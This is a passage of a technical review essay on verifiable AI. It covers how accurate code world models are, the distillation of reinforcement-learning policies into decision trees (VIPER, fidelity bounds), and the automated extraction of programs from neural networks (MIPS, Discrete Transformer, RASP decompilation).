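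In the card game Hand of War, the programs predicted 98 per cent of next states correctly, yet the agent lost 119 of 200 games to an opponent that moved at random, and won 66. In another version, the language model wrote a function that guesses the current hidden state directly instead of the whole history. That agent beat the random player by 122 games to 52, although its programs were no better at predicting the next state. So the first agent's function for guessing hidden cards was probably at fault, which its next-state accuracy did not reveal.

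### A rule that random play rarely meets

A program can also pass an accuracy test because the test doesn't cover the part that is wrong. Suppose a program omits a rule that applies in one of every 10,000 transitions when players move at random. The program is still right 99.99 per cent of the time. If the transitions are independent, a test of N transitions misses the rule with probability (1 − 1/10,000)^N.

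| Random transitions tested | Chance that the rule never comes up |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 37% |
| 30,000 | 5% |
| 100,000 | 0.005% |

Now suppose the rule decides games, so good players steer towards it and it comes up in half their games. If a game lasts 50 moves, the rule comes up once in every 100 transitions, a hundred times as often as in random play. A program that passed a test of 10,000 random transitions could therefore be wrong about the decisive moment in half of the games between good players.

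*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) gives a real example of this, built from the chess variant in the DeepMind study. In the altered game, if both generals are still on the board after 100 moves, the player with more pieces wins. This rule decides 2.5 per cent of random games but about half of the games between competent planners. A test of 40 random games has about a 36 per cent chance (0.975^40) of missing it.

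The main experiment used a hand-written program that was correct except for the missing rule. The program was right about at least 98 per cent of the states its planner visited. In 2,400 games against a planner with the true rules, the program's planner scored 40.4 per cent, counting a draw as half a win. A planner with the true rules scored 49.5 per cent against a copy of itself, so the omission lowered the score by about nine percentage points.

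Aguilar Martín then asked a small version of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to write 20 programs from rules that left out the tiebreak. Nine passed the accuracy test, all on samples of random games in which the tiebreak never came up. These nine scored only 34.5 per cent. Ten others were tested on samples that included the tiebreak, and none passed. The test therefore caught the omission whenever the sample included a tiebreak, but many samples had none.

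Language models did not add the missing tiebreak rule even when Aguilar Martín gave them 54 real transitions in which the tiebreak decided the game. In another trial, the error messages showed the correct result next to the program's result. All 12 programs still lacked the tiebreak, although nine got almost everything else right. When the English rules included the tiebreak, the language model coded it correctly on the first attempt.

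Aguilar Martín concludes that language models translate rules they are given but don't infer missing ones. The experiments support this for one rule in one game, with two sizes of GPT-5.4, but it is much less clear whether it holds for other rules, games or models.

Testing programs on competent play is a better remedy. In Beacon, a tiny game that Aguilar Martín designed for the purpose, a program with a faulty function for guessing hidden states passed 8,156 checks on random play without an error and then lost every game. Replacing one of the 2,000 random games in the test with a game by a competent planner exposed the fault. But this planner used the game's true rules, and no such rules are available for a power grid. Testers would have to let a capable new agent push the grid into unusual states, which are the ones they least want to try out.

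This matters for Dalrymple and colleagues' guarantee, whose bound of (1 − ε)^n assumes that the world model's error rate is at most ε in the situations the agent actually reaches. Measuring the error rate in random play doesn't establish this, because a capable agent may spend most of its time in situations that random play almost never reaches. An omitted rule is also worse for a safety proof than for a game score. For example, if the program omits the rule that a pipe bursts when two valves open together, a verifier using it could prove that a plan to open both at once is safe.

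### Worlds without a rulebook

In ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games, players have to work out the rules and the goal by acting. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) tested an agent that writes a world model while it plays.

The agent is a language model that can edit and run files. It writes Python code to predict how each action changes the screen, and a checking program confirms that the code reproduces everything the agent has observed. The agent then uses the code to search for a plan. As the plan runs in the real game, another program compares each new screen with the prediction and stops the plan at the first difference so that the agent can correct its code.

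Many programs can fit a few observations, and some of them are just lists of special cases. The software that runs the agent therefore repeatedly prompts the agent to simplify the code and replace special cases with general rules. A simpler program is more likely to remain accurate on the next level and is easier for people to read.

Rodionov ran the agent once on each of the 25 public games. With GPT-5.5, it completed 15 games and averaged 58 per cent on the benchmark's official measure, which compares the number of actions an agent needs with the number people need. With GPT-5.4, it completed 8 and averaged 41 per cent.

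Which model did better varied by game. In one game, the agent finished four of the six levels with GPT-5.4 but none with GPT-5.5, even after 1,586 actions. In another, it finished all seven levels with GPT-5.5 and only one with GPT-5.4. The agent played each game only once with each model, so much of this could be chance. Seven of GPT-5.5's ten incomplete games ended early because of technical interruptions or usage limits, so its total might otherwise have been somewhat higher.

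Rodionov suspects that the agent sometimes commits too early to a wrong world model and then keeps refining it instead of considering alternatives. The proposed remedies are to keep several rival models and to choose actions that would distinguish between them. It is also unclear how much the world model contributes to the scores, because Rodionov reports no clean comparison with simpler agents, and preliminary trials suggested that some of them might do about as well.

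Even so, the agent could hardly have completed so many games without working out some of the rules, so the claim that language models only translate rules is too broad. Both studies used GPT-5.4. The most likely reason their results differ is that the puzzle player needs the rules all the time and can repeat an action to see what it does. Aguilar Martín's language models had only records to work from, and the missing rule mattered only at the very end of a game. If that is right, agents will be much better at discovering how a world usually works than its rare hazards.

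Discovery is also far more expensive than translation. Aguilar Martín spent about $2 on language model calls for the whole study. Rodionov's $200-a-month subscription covered two to eight puzzle games before the agent reached its weekly limit, and a hard game could take about 48 hours. An agent in a hospital would have the further problem that it can't try a treatment just to see what happens.

### Chance and movement

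Rodionov points out that the puzzles are deterministic, so one wrong prediction proves that a program is wrong. The repair loop depends on this. Backgammon has dice, but the records treat each roll as a move by an extra player, so the rest of the game is deterministic. Most random events are not labelled separately in this way.

Suppose a zombie in a video game moves towards the player on 70 per cent of turns. Even a perfect program can predict its move correctly only 70 per cent of the time. With five such zombies moving independently, the program gets all five right on about 17 per cent of turns, so a low accuracy may be the best any program can achieve. The program has to give probabilities, and it takes many observations to tell a wrong probability from bad luck.

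Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, deal with this by dividing the world model into hundreds of small programs. One might cover what happens when the player touches a skull, and another how fast the player walks. Each small program i assigns a probability pᵢ to every possible next observation, and the combined prediction is

p(next observation) ∝ p₁^θ₁ × p₂^θ₂ × p₃^θ₃ × …

The weights θ are fitted to the recorded play, and programs with very low weights are dropped.

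The researchers tested the method on two Atari games, Pong and *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player climbs ladders and avoids skulls to reach a key. The programs get a list of objects with positions and speeds rather than the screen image. The list comes from a detector that the researchers had to adjust by hand for each game. On 1,000 random frames of *Montezuma's Revenge*, the combined program predicted the whole next observation correctly 31 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for WorldCoder. For single properties of moving objects, such as speed, the figures were 76 and 58 per cent.

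A planner using the program collected the key even though the program's accuracy was only 31 per cent. A standard reinforcement learning method never scored a point in the game, even after 20 million steps. In Pong, however, the same method far outperformed the planner after that many steps, so the code's main advantage is that it needs little experience.

The planner also did better with some hard constraints that rule out physically impossible scenes. It succeeded in five of nine attempts with them and in two without them, although accuracy was almost the same, at 31 and 30 per cent. Nine attempts are very few, but the result was similar in a modified version of the game, with four successes against two. So both high and low accuracy can mislead. Aguilar Martín's program was at least 98 per cent accurate and lost, while this one usually got the exact next observation wrong, but the planner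 could still use it to find a route to the key.

In *One Life to Learn*, Khan, Prasad and colleagues (2025) used a world with much more randomness. They rebuilt Crafter, a survival game in which the player gathers wood, makes tools and fights zombies, so that a program can read the complete state. An agent played it once without being told the rules, and a language model wrote a small law for each observed change. Each law has a condition and an effect, and makes predictions only about the things it affects. The method then fits a weight to each law so that wrong laws lose their influence.

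Khan and colleagues tested the result by mixing the true next state with between 6 and 10 altered ones that break the rules of the game. Their program ranked the true state first 18.7 per cent of the time, compared with 8.5 per cent for random ranking and 10.8 per cent for fitting the weights as Piriyakulkij and colleagues do. WorldCoder, which assumes a deterministic world, never ranked the true state first. The best program therefore put an impossible outcome ahead of the real one about four times in five, which is far too unreliable for a safety proof, even if the program learned a lot from a single game.

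The program did better at comparing plans. In each of three scenarios, it correctly predicted which of two plans would earn more reward. One scenario compared making a sword before fighting zombies with attacking them at once. Some of the plans took more than 30 steps. But random guessing would get all three right one time in eight, so this is only weak evidence that the program is good enough for planning.

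The accuracy figures in these studies measure different things, so they can't be compared directly. Still, programs are nearly perfect for games with written rules and nothing hidden, unreliable for some games with hidden cards, and often wrong about the details when they have to be learned from a short record of a moving or random world.

All of these worlds are games. Physical machines add quantities that vary continuously, such as temperature and pressure, so that no prediction is exactly right and small errors can grow. *Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models* (2025) concerns neural networks that predict such worlds, and defines when one counts as physically interpretable. There has to be a translation v from the network's internal variables z to the physical ones, and it has to satisfy

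v(dyn(z)) = dyn_phys(v(z)),

where dyn is the network's prediction and dyn_phys is the true physics. In other words, it makes no difference whether one predicts first and then translates, or translates first and then applies the physics. For a thermostat, v would turn the network's internal numbers into a temperature, which would then have to follow the equations for heat loss and heating.

This standard is clear, but it is weaker than requiring readable code, since the network can remain a black box. It is also hard to apply where it would be most useful, because checking the condition directly requires the true equations, and anyone who has those already has a readable world model.

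### Whether people can read the programs

Code has a clear advantage over a black-box simulator because people can check it for a particular rule. Aguilar Martín did this to find out whether the repaired programs had learned the tiebreak. A quick look at the code shows whether the rule is there, which thousands of random tests can fail to reveal. But this only helps if the reader knows the rule should be there. A chess player would notice that a castling rule was missing, but nobody can notice the absence of a drug interaction that medicine hasn't discovered.

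Length is a bigger obstacle. Aguilar Martín describes programs for board games on the scale of kilobytes, which is perhaps a page or two of code. Piriyakulkij and colleagues' world model for *Montezuma's Revenge* has more than 4,000 lines, over 40 per cent of the length of the seL4 operating system kernel. WorldCoder's program for the same game has fewer than 100 lines and could be read in a few minutes, but it wrongly lets the player fly around the map and fire bullets that don't exist in the game.

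Weighted combinations are also harder to follow than their parts. Suppose one small program gives the player an 80 per cent chance of moving left and a 20 per cent chance of standing still, with a weight of 1. Another gives 30 and 70 per cent, with a weight of 2. Each probability is raised to the power of its program's weight, and the results are multiplied. The combined scores are 0.8 × 0.3² = 0.072 for moving left and 0.2 × 0.7² = 0.098 for standing still, so the chance of moving left is about 42 per cent. Each program is easy to read, but a reader needs the weights and some arithmetic to work out the prediction, and in practice there may be many more programs.

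Khan et al. and Piriyakulkij et al. both present interpretability as an advantage of code, but their main experiments measure prediction and planning, not how well people understand the programs. For safety, the most useful experiment would be to remove an important rule from a program of realistic length, show the program to people who know the domain, and count how many notice that the rule is missing.

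## How well policies can be copied into decision trees and programs

Anyone who writes a world model has to learn the rules from past observations or experiments. Copying a policy is easier in this respect, because a trained network returns an action for any input state, including states that would be dangerous to visit. Distillation from behaviour uses only these outputs, so it works without access to the network's weights. Half of the 34 copying methods that Saulières counts use decision trees, and only five use programs.

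### Copying the decisions that matter

The simplest way to copy an agent is to record what it does and fit a tree to the records. The copy can fail badly even if it nearly always agrees with the agent. In cart-pole, a standard test task, a controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. Suppose a tree picks the agent's action in 99 per cent of the states the agent visits. If the tree's mistakes are independent, it makes at least one mistake in 87 per cent of 200-step runs. A mistake may tilt the pole further than the agent ever let it tilt. The records don't cover such states, so the tree is likely to make more mistakes. If the first mistake always brought the pole down, the tree would balance it for only about 86 of the 200 steps on average.

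The usual remedy is DAgger, a repeated cycle of copying and correction. Kohler and colleagues mostly use it, and they found that it produced better copies than plain recording on control tasks and simulated robots.

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, which added a way to make the trees much smaller. Most later work on copying policies into trees builds on VIPER or compares against it.

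1. Run the current tree and record the states it reaches. (In the first round, run the network instead.)
2. Ask the network which action it would take in each of these states, and add the answers to the records.
3. Draw a new training set from all the records, choosing states with a high weight more often.
4. Fit a new tree to this set and go back to step 1.

After a fixed number of rounds, 80 in the case of the Atari game Pong, VIPER keeps the tree that did best in testing. The weight of a state s is

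w(s) = V(s) − min_a Q(s, a).

Q(s, a) is the expected total reward if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the network's policy. V(s) is the expected total if it follows that policy from s onward. The weight is therefore the reward the agent can expect to lose by taking the worst action in that state.

For example, suppose a self-driving car can either drive on or brake, and the records contain 100 states of two types.

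| | Clear road | Obstacle ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Number of records | 90 | 10 |
| Expected reward for driving on | 100 | 0 |
| Expected reward for braking | 99 | 100 |
| Weight | 1 | 100 |

The smallest possible tree takes the same action everywhere. Trained without weights, it learns to drive on, which agrees with the network in 90 records but loses 100 points in each of the other ten. With weights, records with the obstacle make up about 92 per cent of the new training set, so the tree learns to brake. It then agrees with the network in only ten records, but the total loss falls from 1,000 points to 90. Real trees are larger but still too small to keep every distinction the network makes, and the weights influence which ones they keep.

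Bastani and colleagues construct a more extreme case. In a corridor, the network walks left until it reaches a particular square, where it steps down to collect a large reward. A copy that always walks left differs from the network in only one state but earns nothing, while a copy that always walks right differs almost everywhere and collects another reward less than one point smaller than the network's.

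The formula has a weakness, because it uses the worst available action instead of the one the tree is likely to take by mistake. Suppose the car could also drive off a bridge, with an expected reward of 0 in both types of state. Both weights would then be 100, and the weighting would have no effect.

VIPER also needs more than the network's actions. Some networks estimate Q, but others only give a probability for each action. For these, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of the probability in place of Q, which treats a confident choice as an important one. Kohler and colleagues could use VIPER's weighting with only one of the three types of network they copied.

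### How large the trees are

The weighting made the trees much smaller in Pong. VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score of 21, counting both the tests and the actions at the ends of the branches, while DAgger without weights needed 7,967. For a score of 20, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAgger needed 3,459. VIPER therefore needed about six times as many nodes to score 21 as to score 20.

| Task | Nodes in VIPER's tree | Network's score | Tree's score |
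|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot | 9,757 | 4,189 | 4,014 |

The cart-pole tree is a single test with two possible actions, so anyone can read it. The half-cheetah tree lost only 4 per cent of the network's score, but written with one node per line it would be longer than the source code of the seL4 kernel. Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly because proof software handles them well, so this length was not a failure by the paper's standards.

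In the more recent *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) copied networks for ten control tasks into trees with at most 1,024 leaves (the ends of the branches). The trees did almost exactly as well as the networks in three tasks: two versions of a climbing car, each with a different kind of control, and a swinging double pendulum. The table shows the results for the other seven.

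| Task | Network's average return | Tree's average return |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 488 |
| Swimmer | 355 | 355 |
| Pendulum | −174 | −207 |
| LunarLander | 149 | 233 |
| LunarLander, continuous controls | 262 | 236 |
| HalfCheetah | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walker2d | 3,917 | 1,815 |

The trees for the two harder robots lost about half of the return. Whether the walking robot still counts as a success depends on the threshold. Its tree passes the 1,500 that Ringer and Tokic chose as a sign of stable walking, but it would fail the 2,000 that Kohler and colleagues use. The running robot shows that the loss also depends on how good the network was. Ringer and Tokic's tree lost 44 per cent, yet it scored higher than VIPER's with about a fifth of the nodes, because it copied a network twice as good. (The two studies may have used slightly different versions of the task.)

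Ringer and Tokic then pruned the trees. Their most successful method counts how often the policy uses each node, removes the least-used ones, and keeps the change if the return doesn't fall too far. In LunarLander with continuous controls, a tree with 32 leaves averaged 206, just above the 200 needed to solve the task. But several trees with about 120 leaves averaged between 137 and 164, and removing one more leaf from the 32-leaf tree lowered its average to 168. Scores varied so much between episodes that some of these differences are probably due to chance.

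Pruning by use is also a safety risk, because it can remove nodes that are needed only in rare emergencies. Ringer and Tokic noticed that some rarely used nodes are crucial, so they check the return after each cut. But that check can only catch problems that occur during the test.

They also acknowledge that they didn't test whether people find a tree with fewer leaves easier to understand. Kohler and colleagues' two measures of reading effort are a better attempt at measuring this, but they weren't tested with human readers either. In their experiments, the number of inputs was by far the best predictor of how long a good copy takes to compute an action. No type of policy was best everywhere. A small neural network gave the best balance between reward and readability in LunarLander, and a tree did in Pong. The copies almost always matched the original networks on simple control tasks, but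 on robots and Atari games even the best copying method fell short of the originals on average.

Teams of agents need larger trees. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) copied the policies of five simulated drones that exchange messages while searching a grid for three targets. The table shows how fidelity rose with the maximum number of tests on a path through the tree.

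| Maximum depth | Fidelity |
|---|---|
| 10 | 91.2% |
| 12 | 95.4% |
| 15 | 97.9% |
| 20 | 98.3% |

Each drone's tree has about 1,800 tests at depth 15 and about 4,200 at depth 20, so gaining the last 0.4 percentage points requires a tree more than twice as large. The networks capture all three targets in 48.2 per cent of runs, compared with 43.8 per cent for a model built from the depth-15 trees. Farooq and Iqbal suggest that auditors read only the parts of the trees that lead to likely collisions, each of which has 8 to 15 nodes. That is a manageable amount to read, but it only helps if the auditors already know which parts are dangerous.

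### A one-line rule from a trading agent

VIPER has to query the network repeatedly. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli, 2025) avoids this by learning from a fixed set of recorded runs, in some experiments as few as three. The records include the estimated value of every action, not just the one the agent took.

Their copy is linear, which means that it gives each action a score by multiplying every input by a weight and adding up the results. Higher scores make an action more probable. Training maximizes

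(expected advantage) − η × (squared difference from the agent's action probabilities).

The advantage of an action, Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much better taking that action is than following the agent's policy. The first term rewards good decisions, the second rewards imitation, and η sets their balance.

On a pendulum task with 100 possible actions and a mountain-car task with 50, the published graphs show returns close to the network's, but no fidelity figures are reported. The mountain-car policy is small. It has two inputs, position and speed, so with 50 actions it needs about 100 weights. However, a reader has to compare 50 scores to find the most likely action.

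In the most interesting example, an agent trades a financial asset using many inputs, including prices, volumes and the time. The agent consists of boosted decision trees, which are hard to read. The linear copy made a comparable profit and came down to one rule: buy if the best current offers to buy cover more units than the best offers to sell, and otherwise sell. The rule is easy to understand, since heavy demand tends to push the price up. However, the experiment left out transaction costs, and the rule is profitable only without them.

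The rule that Dispoto and colleagues present as an insight into the agent uses two inputs, but their own analysis suggests that the agent relies heavily on most of its inputs. The rule may have kept only the part of the policy that makes it profitable. Without a fidelity figure, it is hard to tell how often the agent's actions match the rule.

### Whether the copy should repeat the agent's mistakes

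Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box*, argues that researchers must choose whether a copy is meant to replace an agent or to explain it. The argument adapts a dilemma that an earlier paper described for classifiers. A replacement should be judged by how well it performs. If the agent stays in use, the copy should be judged by its fidelity to the agent, and outperforming the agent is a bad sign because it means the copy hides the agent's faults. For example, if a trading agent regularly loses money on Friday afternoons, a copy meant to explain the agent has to include this habit, while a copy meant for trading should leave it out.

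Ringer and Tokic's LunarLander tree scored 233 against the network's 149, so it is a good replacement for the network but doesn't explain it well. Dispoto and colleagues' training objective rewarded the copy for profit as well as for agreement with the agent. This is reasonable for finding a profitable rule, but it makes the rule weaker evidence about the agent.

A copy's fidelity to the original policy does not always predict how well it performs. Bewley describes an experiment in which trees copied car-driving agents. The largest trees agreed with the agents in more than 99.9 per cent of unseen test states, but medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) reports similar results for Atari games. In MsPacman, a copy with 82.9 per cent fidelity played badly, while in RoadRunner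 a tree with 54.7 per cent fidelity played better than the network it copied.

High fidelity may also mean very little. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) mentions a MsPacman agent that took the same action throughout the recordings. A decision tree with no tests would match those recordings perfectly.

How closely a copy matches the agent also depends on which states are used to compare them. Bewley distinguishes between the states the agent visits and those the copy visits. VIPER trains on the copy's states, which is right for a copy meant to replace the agent. Someone who wants to understand the agent cares more about the states the agent reaches, or about particular dangerous ones.

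Fidelity doesn't matter for a safety proof about a copy that replaces the agent, but it matters for other evidence of safety. If people trust a network because it has run for five years without an accident, that record gives them little reason to trust a tree that often acts differently.

For a proof about the agent, fidelity is everything, and the level it has to reach is very high. Farooq and Iqbal state a simple bound. Until their first disagreement, the tree and the network follow the same path. If they disagree with probability ε at each step, the chance that they part within H steps is at most Hε, so

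probability of an accident with the network ≤ probability with the tree + Hε.

In Farooq and Iqbal's drone task, H is 200 steps, ε is 0.021 and the trees have a 0.3 per cent chance of a collision. The bound comes to about 4.2, which is useless because no probability can exceed 1. To guarantee that the networks stay below the 1 per cent collision limit, ε would have to be at most 0.000035, which means a fidelity of at least 99.9965 per cent. Confirming this with 95 per cent confidence would take about 86,000 test states with no disagreements. They tested 20,000 states and found disagreements in about 2 per cent.

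The bound assumes that any disagreement could cause a collision, but Farooq and Iqbal found that only 7 per cent of disagreements occurred when another drone was within two squares. They also simulated the networks directly for 10,000 episodes and found a collision rate of 0.2 per cent, close to the figure for the trees. This is reassuring, but the evidence about the networks comes from the simulation, which did not require extracting a tree.

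Bewley accuses Bastani and colleagues of drawing conclusions about a network from proofs about a tree. This seems unfair, because their paper mostly treats the tree itself as the controller to use. They found that their tree for a simplified version of Pong could miss a ball that started near the edge of the screen. They noted that the network handled the same case correctly, but that they couldn't know whether it had other faults.

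### Trees need inputs with names

A tree is only as readable as the quantities it tests. Anyone can understand a test of whether the ball is above the paddle, but a reader learns almost nothing from a test of one pixel's brightness. Bastani and colleagues' Pong network plays from screen images, but their tree uses the positions and movements of the ball and paddle, which another program extracts from the images. Kohler and colleagues likewise use versions of the Atari games that supply lists of objects.

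A decision tree may copy a policy poorly even when its inputs have clear names. Each drone in Farooq and Iqbal's experiment observes 14 numbers, such as its position and velocity. Trees that used only these reached a fidelity of 78.2 per cent. The researchers then designed 50 new inputs by hand, including the distance to the nearest target and the messages from nearby drones, and fidelity rose to 97.9 per cent at the same depth. Part of the reason is that a tree given the distance can check in one test whether a target is within 3.5 squares, while a tree given only separate horizontal and vertical positions has to approximate a circle with many small rectangles.

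Copies in the form of logical rules also depend on hand-made concepts. *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies* (Krishnan, Potts and colleagues, 2026) gave a rule-learning program a vocabulary for chess, with terms such as one piece attacking another. A fork, for example, is a move after which one piece attacks two others. The program learned rules from 1,297 moves by beginners. On 100 test positions, its rules imitated beginners better than random moves did, which is a very low standard. The experiment was small and copied people instead of a network, so it doesn't show that chess programs can't be copied into rules, but its rules fall far short of a readable policy that plays well. Policies written directly as programs also need a hand-made vocabulary. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) uses one, and limits the depth of its programs because larger ones, though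 they perform better, are harder to read.

When named inputs aren't available, researchers can use features learned by a neural network instead. In Qian and colleagues' system, a network compresses four screen images of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers, into 16 features, from which a decision tree chooses the action. Training determines what the features represent, and they have no names. The 2025 paper on SILVER, which also copies Atari agents, reports that feature 12 mattered most for one MsPacman agent, features 13 and 14 for another, and feature 11 for a third. Nobody can tell from these feature numbers whether an agent is reacting to a ghost or a piece of fruit.

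A person can still follow such a tree by comparing numbers, as Qian and colleagues ask their study participants to do. But the network has to calculate the features first, so most of the policy remains a black box. A proof about the tree would also be of little use, because it would be about quantities such as feature 12, while a safety specification is about ghosts. Qian and colleagues use a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to describe the copied policies in plain English, but the model is another black box, and somebody has to check its descriptions.

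Named inputs don't remove the problem in the real world either, because something has to produce them. A car's tree might contain the rule "brake if a pedestrian is within 20 metres". If a neural network detects the pedestrians, a proof about the tree doesn't cover a pedestrian whom the detector misses. Bastani and colleagues defend named inputs on the grounds that most safety proofs need a model of the world in the same terms anyway. This is a good reply when comparing policies with world models, since both need the same translation from pixels to objects. Piriyakulkij and colleagues' code world models also relied on an object detector.

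Copying a network's behaviour can't supply the missing feature names, because the network's actions don't show what feature 12, for example, stands for. Finding that out requires looking inside the network.

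## How far automated mechanistic interpretability turns networks into programs

Dalrymple and colleagues' alternative to a world model depends on software for mechanistic interpretability, which examines a network's weights instead of copying its actions. So far, the only whole networks such software has turned into programs are small ones that had learned simple tasks. In language models, programs have replaced some components. In game-playing agents, researchers have explained how a network plans but have not extracted its whole policy.

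### Extracting a program for binary addition

*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao et al., 2024) reports the first test of Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal. The test used MIPS, a system that trains a network on examples of a task and converts the network into a Python program without human help.

The networks are recurrent, which means that they read a sequence one item at a time and store what they need to remember in a list of numbers called the hidden state. At each step i, the network computes

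hᵢ = f(hᵢ₋₁, xᵢ) and yᵢ = g(hᵢ),

where x is the input, h the hidden state and y the output. A program that reproduces f and g therefore reproduces the whole network. MIPS looks for one in four steps.

1. It trains networks of different sizes and keeps the smallest it can find that makes no errors on a test.
2. It simplifies the weights. Many different sets of weights give exactly the same behaviour, so MIPS switches to an equivalent set with more zeros and whole numbers. It also rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.
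3. It records the hidden state over many examples and checks whether the recorded points form separate clusters or a regular grid. If they do, it labels each cluster or grid point with bits or integers.
4. The network now amounts to a table that gives the next label for each label and input. MIPS searches for a short formula that reproduces the table and puts it into a Python loop.

In one task, the network adds two ten-digit binary numbers and receives one digit of each at a time. Its hidden states form four tight clusters, which is enough to store two bits. MIPS doesn't know which cluster stands for which pair of bits, so it tries all 24 possible labellings and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. If the two bits are a and b and the incoming digits are c and d, the program's rules are

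next a = b XOR c XOR d

next b = 1 if b + c + d > 1, otherwise 0.

The XOR of several bits is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Bit a is the output and bit b is the carry, so this is ordinary column addition in base two. The table shows the program adding 3 (0011) and 6 (0110).

| Column, from the right | Digit of 3 | Digit of 6 | Carry in | Output | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
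| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

From the bottom up, the outputs are 1001, which is 9.

Michaud and colleagues then used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, to prove that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly. This is much stronger than a test, since a batch of 65,536 examples covers at most 6 per cent of the million or so pairs of ten-digit binary numbers. A proof only has to cover the eight combinations of two digits and a carry, then apply the same argument to every column. The researchers produced the proof by hand, although they think this step should be automatic.

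The simplification in the second step makes the programs much easier to read. For a network that adds the last five numbers it has seen, MIPS without this step wrote a short Python program with lines such as "next_b = b-c-d-e+x+480". With the step, it wrote a short Python program that stores the last five numbers and adds them up.

### Where the extraction fails

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, which tried to write each program from examples, solved 30 but failed on 13 that MIPS solved. Newer language models would probably do better, but the comparison still shows that extracting a program from a network can succeed where a language model can't guess the rule from examples.

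The benchmark includes only tasks that a network had learned perfectly, so in the other 30 cases MIPS failed to extract a program from a network that had learned the task. Michaud and colleagues identify two main causes. In some networks, noise blurs the clusters, so the table contains a few wrong entries and no simple formula fits it. Other networks store information in continuous quantities, but MIPS assumes a limited number of distinct states, so it failed on tasks that require finding the most common number in a list.

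MIPS fails even on some very simple tasks. It extracted addition in base 2 but not in bases 3 through 7, and a running total modulo 3 (the remainder after division by 3) but not modulo 4 through 8. In each case, a programmer could turn the extracted rule into the others by changing a single number. So extraction can fail because of how the network stores its information, even when a short rule exists and the network has learned the task.

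The amount of computation the method needs also grows quickly. Two bits have 24 possible labellings, three have 40,320, and four have about 21 trillion. The largest hidden state in the study had 81 numbers, while large language models use thousands at every layer.

MIPS solved three of the four tasks that use Newton's laws of motion, including motion under gravity and on a spring. The programs it extracted for these tasks predict how an object will move, so they are small world models. Extraction could therefore help produce interpretable world models as well as interpretable policies.

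### Building the network to be readable

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, are harder to convert into programs than MIPS's small recurrent networks because they often store several features in overlapping combinations of the same numbers. An automated method that looks for separate variables may not find any.

*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by changing the network. Its Discrete Transformer keeps every intermediate result as a separate number and never overwrites it. Each attention head, which moves information between positions, can copy only one number from one position. Small sub-networks do all other calculations, usually taking two numbers and returning one. Early in training, each part can use a mixture of inputs, but training gradually restricts it to specific ones.

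Software then works out what each part does. It checks whether an attention head always looks back a fixed number of places, or always picks the largest or smallest recent value. It fits a formula to each sub-network and combines the pieces, working backwards from the output. For a network that computes the parity of the last two bits, the raw program is full of constants such as 3.57 and −0.41, but it simplifies to

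yₜ = xₜ + xₜ₋₁ − 2xₜxₜ₋₁,

which is 1 when exactly one of the two bits is 1.

The programs extracted from the Discrete Transformer replace the entire network. On 24 tasks with whole-number answers, they have a reported accuracy of 100 per cent on 20, compared with 21 for MIPS. The four failures are division by 3 (67 per cent), motion in a magnetic field (2 per cent), checking whether brackets balance (98 per cent) and binary addition (99 per cent). An adder that is right 99 per cent of the time does well on a test, but nobody can prove that it adds correctly. Unlike MIPS, the Discrete Transformer also handles continuous quantities, such as the height of a falling object. However, the researchers left out tasks whose rules their formula search can't express, such as recognising palindromes.

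Designers can also influence what kind of program they get. A network that had to find the larger of two numbers normally used arithmetic. When Zhang, Bi and colleagues removed the sub-networks, it learned to find the larger number with an attention head and copy it.

This design makes the network less powerful. Because each head copies only one value, a task that combines information from many positions may need more layers as the input gets longer. The experiments were also small. Since the network must have this design from the start, the method is closer to direct synthesis than to extraction from a black box.

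### Decompiling ordinary transformers

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) starts from small, standard transformers. RASP is a programming language whose operations match those of a transformer, which selects positions, combines information from them, and transforms the result at each position.

They prove that an exact translation into a version of RASP exists if a simpler linear operation can replace the network's normalisation steps. The program grows exponentially with the number of layers, so it is no easier to read than the network. Their software therefore removes every part that has little effect on the output and replaces learned tables of numbers with simple named operations where it can. They call the result faithful if it makes the same predictions as the network on at least 90 per cent of inputs.

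The method often produced short programs for networks that still worked on inputs longer than those they were trained on. One program finds the most common symbol by counting, and another checks brackets by keeping count of them. The method didn't succeed on networks that failed on longer inputs.

These results support the argument that a network that works in new situations must be using a short rule, at least on tasks where one exists. But the networks auditors most need to understand, those that behave unpredictably outside their training, seem to be the hardest to turn into programs.

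A 90 per cent threshold is also far too low to prove anything about the network itself, since Farooq and Iqbal's bound was useless even at 98 per cent fidelity.

### Replacing parts of a language model

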